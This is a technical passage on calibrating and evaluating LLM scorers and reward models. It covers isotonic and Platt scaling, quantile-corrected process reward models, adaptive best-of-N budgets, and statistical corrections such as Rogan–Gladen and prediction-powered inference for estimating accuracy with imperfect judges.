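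*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the chance of being correct never falls as the score rises. It sorts the answers by score and uses each answer's label as its initial estimate. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two groups and averages their labels, repeating until the estimates never fall. For the seven candidates in the earlier ROC example, the labels from the lowest score to the highest are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The method merges the candidates scoring 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 into one group with an estimate of 2/3. This removes the dent in the ROC curve caused by the wrong candidate at 0.8.

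The seven estimates add up to 3, the number of correct candidates. Isotonic regression always preserves the average label. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses this property to estimate a model's average quality from a judge's scores. But isotonic regression also relies on one label to give the top candidate a 100% chance of being correct, so it needs more data than Platt scaling. The merged groups create ties, so a pipeline should keep the original scores for ranking.

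With enough labels, isotonic regression and Platt scaling can perform about equally well. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) applied both to the probability that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to its own answer being true. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, the ECE was 0.058 after isotonic regression and 0.059 after Platt scaling.

Rescaling a miscalibrated score can reveal that it is informative. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) studied scores for deciding which answers to automate and which to send to a human. One trained head was underconfident, partly because its training gave less weight to correct answers, and its Brier score only matched that of a constant guess. Platt scaling reduced its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and made its Brier score better than the constant guess's.

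If a score carries little information about whether an output is correct, rescaling it produces something close to the constant guess. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tried both repairs on uncertainty scores for generated programs. The Brier scores improved greatly, but the skill scores stayed near zero. The rescaled scores reflected how often the programs worked overall but gave a developer almost no help in identifying which ones worked.

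A single function also can't correct errors that differ between prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the same reward score may correspond to different probabilities for a coding question and a creative writing prompt. The free constant in Bradley–Terry scores makes this worse, but it cancels when two answers are compared, so a reward model can still be calibrated for comparisons. *WildReward* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to the difference between two answers' scores and reached an ECE of 2.8%. This gives the probability that one answer is better than the other, but both may be wrong.

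Developers can also build calibration into training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts probabilities for ordered levels of quality. Its best 32-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 5.2% and an accuracy of 91% on RewardBench, compared with 26.7% and 70% for an untuned Qwen model of the same size.

### Why process reward models are too optimistic

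People often read a PRM's score for an unfinished solution as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. That probability depends on which generator finishes the solution, since a weak generator is more likely than a strong one to fail after a correct start or to leave a mistake uncorrected. The PRM's only input is the text, so it gives an unfinished solution the same score whichever generator will finish it.

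Park and colleagues measured the resulting errors with rollouts. They took 500 problems from the MATH training set and had each of six generators write eight solutions per problem. After each step of a solution, the same generator wrote eight completions, and the share that ended correctly became the label for that step. They used these labels to correct the PRM, then tested the corrected PRM on MATH-500 and on the harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

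Their correction uses *quantile regression*. Many different partial solutions look alike to a PRM, so its best guess is an average over a range of true success rates. A quantile describes that range. For example, the true rate lies below the 10% quantile in 10% of cases. To predict the quantile at level $\beta$, training minimises

$$L_\beta = \beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - q) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ q - \tilde p)$$

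where $q$ is the prediction and $\tilde p$ the label. At $\beta = 0.1$, predicting 0.1 too high costs 0.09 and predicting 0.1 too low costs only 0.01, which pushes the prediction down until it is too high in just 10% of cases. Park and colleagues gave the PRM three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and fine-tuned a small part of the network for each generator.

The table shows calibration errors for the Qwen PRM, using the 50% quantile after the correction. The last two columns weight every bin equally, however few scores it contains.

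| Generator and test | ECE before | ECE after | Equal-weight error before | Equal-weight error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

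The correction helped most where the PRM's error was largest, and it made little difference for the better generators on MATH-500. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the equal-weight error rose. The 0.004 error for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is weak evidence, because the model solves only 0.4% of those problems per attempt and a constant guess of zero would have done about as well. The AIME result for R1-Qwen-7B is better evidence, because that model solves 14% of the problems and the correction was trained only on MATH problems.

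Temperature scaling and isotonic regression worked for weak generators, whose chances of success the PRM overestimated almost everywhere, but they typically failed on AIME. Both methods adjust a given score by the same amount on every problem, while the fine-tuned PRM can also use the question's topic and how far the solution has got.

### Setting the number of candidates

With calibrated probabilities, a pipeline can draw few candidates for easy problems and many for hard ones. If each candidate is correct with probability $p$, coverage is $1-(1-p)^N$, and setting this equal to a target $C$ gives

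$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. Park and colleagues call this *instance-adaptive scaling*. For a target of 99% and a true $p$ of 0.5, the formula gives 6.6, so the pipeline needs seven candidates. The next table shows what happens if the true probability is 0.5 but the PRM reports something else.

| Reported probability | Candidates drawn | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 | 99.99% |
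| 0.5 | 7 | 99.2% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 75% |

Underestimating the probability wastes compute, while overestimating it loses correct answers. Even an estimate that is calibrated on average can miss the coverage target. Suppose a PRM gives 0.5 for a group of problems, and the true probability is 0.2 for half of them and 0.8 for the others. Seven candidates give 79% coverage on the harder half and almost 100% on the easier half, or about 90% overall. Park and colleagues therefore use the 10% quantile in the formula. Here it would be 0.2, which requires 21 candidates and gives at least 99% coverage on both halves.

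The target is for coverage, so accuracy reaches it only if the scorer picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. At a base accuracy of 0.5, rejection sampling with the running example's scorer (a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1) is right at most 90% of the time, whatever target the developer sets.

In the experiments, the PRM's score for the question alone determined the number of candidates, up to 64. The uncorrected Qwen PRM overestimated the chance of success so much that the formula gave an average of 1.04 candidates per MATH-500 problem. This average was the same for all six generators, although the weakest solved 23% of the problems per attempt and the strongest 80%. Accuracy was therefore no better than with a single answer.

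After the correction, R1-Qwen-7B drew about 20 candidates per problem and reached 85.7%, compared with 86.4% for a fixed 64. Llama-3.2-1B drew about 41 and reached 46.2%, compared with 47.6%. The correction only set the number of candidates, and the original PRM still chose among them. A fixed budget of 20 might also have come close to the result for 64, and Park and colleagues don't claim that their method beats every fixed budget. Its advantage is that nobody has to know the right budget beforehand. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the method drew about a quarter as many candidates as on the hardest.

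The method saved little on AIME, where it used 91 to 100% of the maximum. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 26.7% with a fixed 64 to 18.0% with the method, while Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 11.7% to 18.9%. With only 60 problems, these differences are probably mostly noise. For problems this hard, a developer might do better to use the low probability as a reason to decline or to call a stronger model.

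### Calibration by optimal transport

With quantile regression, the developer has to choose the quantiles before training. The model also learns each quantile separately, so its 90% quantile can come out below its 80% quantile, which is impossible by definition. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems by learning all the quantiles as one function.

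Their method comes from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. When the cost is squared distance and the values lie on a line, the optimal plan keeps them in order. For example, it moves scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 to success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. A higher score can never move to a lower success rate, so the quantiles can't cross. Ma and colleagues have a network learn the plan as the slope of a convex function, because such a slope never decreases. The plan is *conditional* because the network also takes the PRM's hidden state as input and can learn a different plan for each kind of partial solution.

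The study used the same kind of rollout labels on 500 MATH problems, 80% of them for training. With the Qwen PRM, transport lowered ECE by 70% on average for MATH and by 52% for AIME. A quantile regression baseline lowered it by 47% and 25%, respectively.

| Generator and test | ECE before | Quantile baseline | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MATH | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
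| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The MATH figures are probably too favourable, because they include the problems used for training. The baseline was a single linear layer on the PRM's hidden states, which is weaker than Park and colleagues' fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that transport is better than their method. The two papers' numbers also aren't directly comparable. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the ECE before any correction is 0.51 in one paper and 0.77 in the other, although Ma and colleagues took their calibration data from Park and colleagues.

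With other PRMs, transport sometimes made calibration worse. For ReasonEval scoring Qwen-2.5-7B, it doubled the ECE on MATH from 0.10 to 0.20 and raised it on AIME from 0.59 to 0.67. For the Math-Shepherd PRM, it increased the ECE on AIME by 48% on average, and for one generator from 0.22 to 0.54. Math-Shepherd's scores had been the least overconfident of the three PRMs on AIME, so a correction learned on easier problems could do more damage. Ma and colleagues add that transport can't recover useful probabilities from a PRM that ranks solutions badly.

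A developer should therefore test any correction on labelled problems like those the pipeline will handle, and keep the original scores if they do better. A correction that helps on average across six generators may not help with a different one.

### Comparing scorers with the same labels

Rescaling can give almost any scorer a low ECE, so a fair comparison uses Brier scores after rescaling every scorer with the same labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this in November 2026 for their trained head on a Qwen model (the *decision readout*), the same model's token probabilities (the *softmax judge*) and the Skywork reward model. They randomly split each benchmark's questions in half 20 times, each time fitting Platt scaling on 100 labelled items from one half and testing on the other. The Brier scores below are comparable only within a row.

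| Benchmark | Skywork reward model | Decision readout | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of single answers | 0.217 | **0.184** | 0.222 |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | **0.297** | 0.373 |
| RM-Bench | **0.079** | 0.160 | 0.219 |
| RewardBench 2 | **0.153** | 0.214 | 0.215 |

On single answers, the decision readout and the softmax judge had almost the same ECE after rescaling, 0.058 and 0.059. Their Brier scores differed because the readout was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. About 47% of the answers were correct, so predicting 47% every time would give a Brier score of 0.249. Relative to that baseline, the readout had a skill score of about 26%, compared with 11% for the softmax judge and 13% for the reward model. The readout did better without any labels than either of the others did with 1,600.

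Agnihotri and Kapoor chose the benchmarks and wrote the questions for the winning model, which their employer built. But the Skywork model had the better Brier score in all 20 splits on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which consist of the kind of preference comparisons that model was trained on. So the results support using a scorer trained for the specific decision more than any one design.

### Recalibrating for a new generator

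A calibrated probability combines evidence about the answer with the generator's base accuracy. Suppose a developer fits Platt scaling on answers from a generator that is right half the time, and a certain score maps to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If a weaker generator is right only 20% of the time, its odds before scoring are a quarter of the first generator's. The same score then corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, or 50%, even if the scorer treats both generators' right and wrong answers alike.

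Harder problems have the same effect. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their readout to answers of mixed difficulty, then used it on problems that a small Qwen model mostly failed. It predicted a 28% chance of success on average, but the actual success rate was 17%. Its ranking held up better than its probabilities, still placing right answers above wrong ones 89% of the time.

A Platt fit on mathematics answers lowered the readout's ECE on general knowledge, instruction following, science and code, but raised the softmax judge's ECE on all four. Code remained the readout's worst subject. Before rescaling, only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 were correct. A model that reads a program without running it can easily miss a rare input that makes the program fail. Refitting with 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE on code from 0.14 to 0.09.

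In practice, the share of wrong answers that a scorer passes also depends on which model generated them. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed a larger share of the stronger generator's wrong answers, a split that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.004). A developer who upgraded the generator without changing the threshold would usually let through a larger share of the new generator's mistakes than of the old one's.

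Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 reward models passed more of the stronger generator's wrong answers than of the weaker one's, about what chance would give. The reward models gave higher scores to both the right and wrong answers from the stronger generator, perhaps because its answers are better written, but they were no worse at telling them apart. A higher threshold compensates for the higher scores. Unit tests can't be corrected this way because they have no threshold.

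Matching the true positive rate in this way requires only labeled correct answers. With 100 of them, the true positive rate of a threshold set to pass 90% has a standard error of about three percentage points. Estimating the false positive rate or refitting Platt scaling also requires wrong answers, which must come from the new generator because the old one's mistakes may score lower.

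## Estimating a model's accuracy with an imperfect scorer

An evaluator who wants to know how often a model is right can run a scorer over thousands of its answers and report the *pass rate*, the share that the scorer accepts. In the running example (a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1), a model with a true accuracy of 30% has a pass rate of 34%. Writing $q$ for the pass rate,

$$q = \pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + \pi\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

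The example scorer's pass rate therefore ranges from 10% for a model that is never right to 90% for one that always is. It overstates accuracy when the true value is below 50% and understates it when the true value is above 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an FPR of 0.3 in its main example. With that FPR, the example scorer's pass rate would be too high for every model below 75% accuracy.

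If the scorer had the same error rates on every model, pass rates would still rank the models correctly, though the gaps between pass rates would be a fifth smaller than the gaps in accuracy. But error rates differ between models. Suppose a second model is right only 25% of the time, and its wrong answers pass 20% of the time instead of 10%. Its pass rate is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 37.5%, so it appears to beat the first model.

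Using an imperfect judge's answers as the answer key can completely reverse the ranking of models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers models that get right everything the judge does, and more. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 true-or-false questions. A model that is right on 85 disagrees with the judge on five and scores 95, while a model that is right on 95 disagrees on 15 and scores 85. In a less extreme case, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This badly scrambled the order of the ten leading models of July 2024.

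Scoring more answers only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure. With 10,000 answers, the usual 95% confidence interval around the example's pass rate runs from 33.1% to 34.9%, which excludes the true accuracy of 30%. In the experiments in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, 95% intervals computed from raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 runs.

### Correcting for known error rates

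Solving the equation above for π gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For the first model this is (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8, or 30%, and for the second (0.375 − 0.2)/0.7, or 25%. Each model needs its own error rates. Using the first model's rates for the second gives 34%, which still wrongly ranks the second model above the first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that sharing one set of rates between models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) relaxes a related assumption by building the two rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate and letting them vary between regions of the output space.

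Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies every error in the numerator, and people have to estimate the two rates from labelled answers. If the scorer grades $M$ answers and people label $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{M} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

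With 10,000 scored answers and 200 labelled ones (60 correct, 140 wrong), the running example's 95% interval is 30% ± 5.3 percentage points. The first term contributes only about 5% of the variance, so scoring more answers would hardly help. A judge with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 would give an interval of ±34 points, while the 200 labels alone would give ±6.4 points.

Lee and colleagues give about 200 labels as enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. That example is unusually favourable. Its pass rate is 30%, which is what a model that is never right would get, and the interval is short because it can't extend below zero. At a pass rate of 50%, their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide for the same 200 labels. They also derive how to divide labels between correct and wrong answers. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio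 is roughly

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \frac{1-q}{q}\sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}}$$

or about two wrong answers for each correct one in the running example. Nobody knows which answers are wrong before labelling them, so this mainly helps an evaluator who can draw on an existing labelled pool.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers to estimate how often two items were similar. Its classifier had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones (3.2%). Whenever the classifier flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the formula gave a negative estimate for the share of similar pairs, which the study replaced with zero. The study redrew both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times so that its intervals reflected the uncertainty in each.

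### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average without estimating a TPR or an FPR. The evaluator scores everything, has people label a random subset, and uses that subset to measure how far the scorer is off on average:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(z_j-s_j)$$

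Here $s$ is 1 if the scorer accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it, and $z$ is the human label. The first sum is over the $M$ unlabeled answers, and the second is over the $m$ labeled ones.

Suppose the scorer accepts 34% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. People label 200 more and find 61 correct, while the scorer accepts 70 of those 200. The scorer therefore overstates accuracy on the labelled answers by 9/200, or 4.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 34 − 4.5, or 29.5%. If the labelled answers are chosen at random, this estimate is right on average however bad the scorer is.

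A poor scorer can still make the estimate noisier than the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the scorer an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\pi_\lambda = \bar z_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar s_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar s_{\text{labelled}}\big)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the scorer. In the running example, accepted answers are correct 79% of the time and rejected ones 5%, so each extra acceptance in the sample corresponds to only about 0.75 extra correct answers. With 200 labels and 10,000 scores, the best weight is slightly lower, at 0.73, and the estimate is 30.5 + 0.73 × (34 − 35), or 29.8%.

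The table gives the 95% margins, in percentage points, for a model with 30% accuracy, 200 random labels and 10,000 further scored answers.

| Method | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1 | TPR 0.6, FPR 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.4 | ±6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.3 | ±34 |
| PPI | ±4.4 | ±8.5 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±4.1 | ±6.2 |

This order holds in general. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no method does better than PPI++ with the best weight.

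Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labels come from a different set of answers. Suppose the labelled set is easier, with 60% of its answers correct, but the scorer still accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The scorer accepts 58% of that set, so PPI adds 2 points to the model's 34% pass rate and estimates 36%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. But a random sample of the model's own answers is usually easier to arrange than constant error rates, particularly when the scorer accepts stronger models' mistakes more often. Sites that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next don't produce a simple random sample, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to that case.

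### Getting more from each label

PPI works best when scores approximate probabilities. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) therefore uses the labelled answers to calibrate the scores before applying the correction. It proves that linear calibration is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. Isotonic regression gives the lowest large-sample variance of any rescaling that never reverses the order of two scores. It can improve on PPI++ only if the scorer has more than two grades.

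In an independent test, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) combined judges' scores with human preference labels for a quarter of the items, in eight configurations. Isotonic calibration reduced the mean squared error by 4 to 35% compared with using the labels alone, and linear calibration by 6 to 38%, so the more flexible isotonic method had no visible advantage. Both reductions almost disappeared when Liu and colleagues used the scores to choose which items to label.

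Their method is *stratified sampling*. It sorts the answers into ten bins by score, has humans label the same share of each bin, and averages the bins' mean labels, weighted by bin size. This removes the error that comes from drawing too many high-scoring or low-scoring answers by chance. The running example's scorer gives only two bins, accepted and rejected. The average variance of the labels within these bins is 0.084, compared with 0.21 overall, so a stratified sample is as precise as a simple random sample with 2.5 times as many labels. PPI++ gives the same gain when the number of scored answers is unlimited, which explains why adding it to stratified sampling helps so little.

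Moving more labels to the bins where the scorer seems uncertain is riskier. Across 19 systems that answer questions with citations, the effect on squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scorer was nearly certain about its top bin, so that bin got 5 labels instead of 25, although people found that 23% of the answers there lacked support. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) had better results with a similar idea, reducing squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling at 70 labels.

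*Causal Judge Evaluation* instead uses one set of labels for several models. It fits isotonic regression on labelled answers from a base model, optionally adjusting for answer length, and applies the fitted function to every other model's scores. It was tested on five configurations of model and instructions, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. With labels for 5% of the prompts, it ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly. The average across all label budgets and sample sizes was 94%. Its 95% intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time.

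For each new configuration, the method checks whether the fitted function still holds by testing whether the average gap between labels and predictions is zero on a small labelled sample. One configuration, designed to be unhelpful, had a gap of −0.31, so the method did not report its absolute quality.

The paper reports a 14-fold saving, assuming one label costs as much as 16 judge calls. Counting each judge call as one unit, labelling every answer from all five configurations would cost 80 units per prompt. Judging all five costs 5 units, and labelling 5% of one configuration's answers adds 0.8, which gives roughly the reported saving. The comparison is therefore with labelling every answer, and it does not show how many labels would give equal precision without a judge. The labels also came from GPT-5 instead of people, and a language model judge may well agree more with another language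 model than with human experts.

### Certifying a best-of-N curve

Evaluators also report how accuracy grows with N when a scorer selects the best of N candidates, and readers use this curve to decide how many candidates to generate. Separate 95% intervals at each N don't account for this choice, since the estimate at the N that looks best is probably too high partly by chance. To choose N safely, readers need a band that contains the whole curve with 95% probability.

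*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) calculates how many answers are needed to estimate accuracy on 100 MMLU-Pro questions for every number of candidates N up to 64. Generating 64 candidates per question takes 6,400 answers and gives an unbiased curve. Certifying the whole curve to within 3.1 points with a standard fixed design takes 192,000. Many of those answers are needed because the design allows for uncertainty about which questions were sampled, even though the benchmark is a fixed list. At N = 64, differences between questions account for about three quarters of the variance in whether a selected answer is correct.

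The method draws two fresh batches of candidates for every question in each round. Disagreement between the two batches measures the noise that remains within a question, and the audit stops when the band is narrow enough. The method certified the MMLU-Pro curve with 79,133 answers. On 185 other sets of scored answers, it used 0.74 times as many answers as the rival method that needed the fewest for N up to 64, and 0.53 times as many for N up to 1,024. Its band contained the true curve in all 3,255 runs.

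The method needs far fewer labels than answers, because only a candidate that scores higher than every earlier one in its batch can change the selection. The $k$-th candidate has probability $1/k$ of doing so, so a batch of 64 needs about 4.7 labels on average. If all the batches were full, the MMLU-Pro study would have needed roughly 5,900 labels. A script can check that many multiple-choice answers in seconds, but experts could not grade that many open-ended answers so quickly. The certificate also applies only to those 100 questions, and a claim about new questions of the same kind would require more labels.

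### The limit on label savings

Dorner and colleagues prove how much a judge can help in the first place. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the true labels. For any unbiased estimator that uses a random labelled sample, each label is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

ordinary labels, however many answers the judge scores. PPI++ reaches this limit as the number of scored answers grows. For the running example, $\rho^2$ is 0.60 and each label is worth 2.5. If the same scorer evaluates a model that is right 95% of the time, $\rho^2$ falls to 0.25 and each label is worth only 1.3.

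Their main theorem is that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if a judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. A small example suggests why. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, and a judge with 95% agreement rejects all five wrong answers and five right ones. The 90 accepted answers need no further checking, but half of the rejected answers are right. Knowing the judge's verdicts therefore reduces the average variance of a label only from 0.0475 to 0.025, a factor of 1.9, and this is close to the best case for a judge that makes five errors. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would also have 95% agreement, but its verdicts would give no information about which answers are wrong.

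In tests with models from 2024, a judge's yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of each label only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, and Llama 3.1 405B slightly more than doubled a label's value when it judged a model 5% less accurate than itself.

Later results mostly agree. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Chatbot Arena contests between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with 10% of the human votes (41 to 49) as labels. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan–Gladen gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide. The votes alone would give intervals of 24 to 26 points by the usual formula, so the judges apparently did not reduce the number of votes needed. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on older Arena data with Rogan–Gladen, and none improved on human votes alone,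 although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did improve on human votes alone on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Liu and colleagues report the clearest gains beyond a factor of two. For at least ten of the 19 citation systems, stratified sampling reduced the squared error by a factor of between 2 and 3. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at its task. Here, checking whether a passage supports an answer is probably easier than finding both the passage and the answer. If the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, Dorner and colleagues' bound for PPI rises to $2/\varepsilon$, or 4 for a judge with half as many mistakes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* avoids the limit by assuming instead that labels from one model also apply to the next, and it has to use some labels to test that assumption.

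### How many labels to collect

The next table gives the approximate number of random labels needed for a 95% interval, with and without the running example's scorer. The numbers apply if the scorer grades an unlimited number of further answers and its error rates stay the same.

| True accuracy | Margin | Labels alone | Labels with the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | ±5 points | 320 | 130 |
| 30% | ±3 points | 900 | 360 |
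| 95% | ±3 points | 200 | 150 |
| 95% | ±1 point | 1,820 | 1,360 |

For a first evaluation, Liu and colleagues recommend labelling the same share of each score bin and averaging the human labels. This requires no fitted correction, and a misleading score can't bias the result. With only 100 labels, they found five bins better than ten on one dataset, because many of the ten bins received only two labels each. Labels used to choose a judge or fit a panel should not also be used to validate it, and Zhu and colleagues reserve a separate set for each purpose.

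Two models being compared should answer the same prompts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that using different prompts raised the variance of PPI comparisons by 11 to 167% on average across six machine translation datasets. Measuring the difference between a 95% and a 94% accurate model to within one percentage point takes about 4,000 labelled answers from each model on different prompts. On shared prompts it takes about 1,900 from each, if exactly one model is right on 5% of the prompts. With shared prompts, the share of labels that a scorer saves is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a scorer with a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the labels.

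An evaluator who reuses error rates from an earlier model needs some labeled outputs from the new model to check them. In the opening example, the second model's FPR was 20% instead of 10%. A random sample of about 130 labeled outputs from that model would include roughly 100 wrong answers, enough to detect the change about 85% of the time.

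## Benchmarks for scorers and what they predict

Labelling answers takes time, so developers often choose a scorer by its result on a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts and answers already labelled to show which answers are better. The result is how often the scorer's scores agree with those labels. Developers use these results to choose both scorers for ranking candidate answers and reward models for training, but so far the results have been a better guide for ranking.

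### What the benchmarks measure

In the simplest test, a scorer rates one better and one worse answer to each prompt, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Other benchmarks use one right answer and three wrong ones per prompt and require the right answer to outscore all three, so guessing gives 25%.

Accuracy at ordering pairs can't be compared directly with accuracy at picking the right answer out of four. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a scorer that orders 70% of pairs correctly picks the right answer out of four 47% of the time. A scorer that orders 80% of pairs correctly picks it 61% of the time, and one that orders 90% correctly picks it 78% of the time.

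A third kind of test samples many answers to each prompt from one generator and computes the AUROC, the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. Frick and colleagues did this in their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and used the same answers to plot how often each scorer's top choice is correct as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. On Python tasks, many scorers' accuracy rose and then fell as candidates were added, a weakness that a test on pairs doesn't show.

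ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, tests the individual step scores of process reward models. It has 3,400 solutions to maths problems in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A scorer has to find that step or report that the solution has no errors. The main result is the *F1 score*, here the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions. A scorer that is right on 90% of the flawless solutions and 30% of the flawed ones gets 45%, though the ordinary average is 60%. One that never reports an error gets zero. Two scorers with the same F1 can still rank whole solutions differently, partly because the ranking depends on how a pipeline combines the step scores.

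### How the benchmarks are built

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (answering the question asked) and ties. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Many earlier benchmarks reused prompts from popular tests of language models, which makes it harder to tell whether a good result reflects skill or familiarity with the prompts.

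The method for deciding which answers are right differs by domain. Scripts check whether answers follow instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". For factuality, two language models have to agree on which answers contain errors. In mathematics, a majority vote among sampled answers provisionally determined the right answer, and Malik and colleagues then checked every example by hand. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, except in the ties domain, where questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow have several right answers. To do well on ties, a scorer must score every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap between the two groups larger than the spread among the right answers.

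The published results cover models up to 2025. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average, 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5% but scored 89.8% in mathematics, compared with 77.6% for the Skywork model, so the average is a poor guide for a developer who needs to rank maths solutions. Precise instructions were the hardest domain, with a best result of 66.3%. That domain has only 160 prompts, so the figure is uncertain by about plus or minus seven percentage points.

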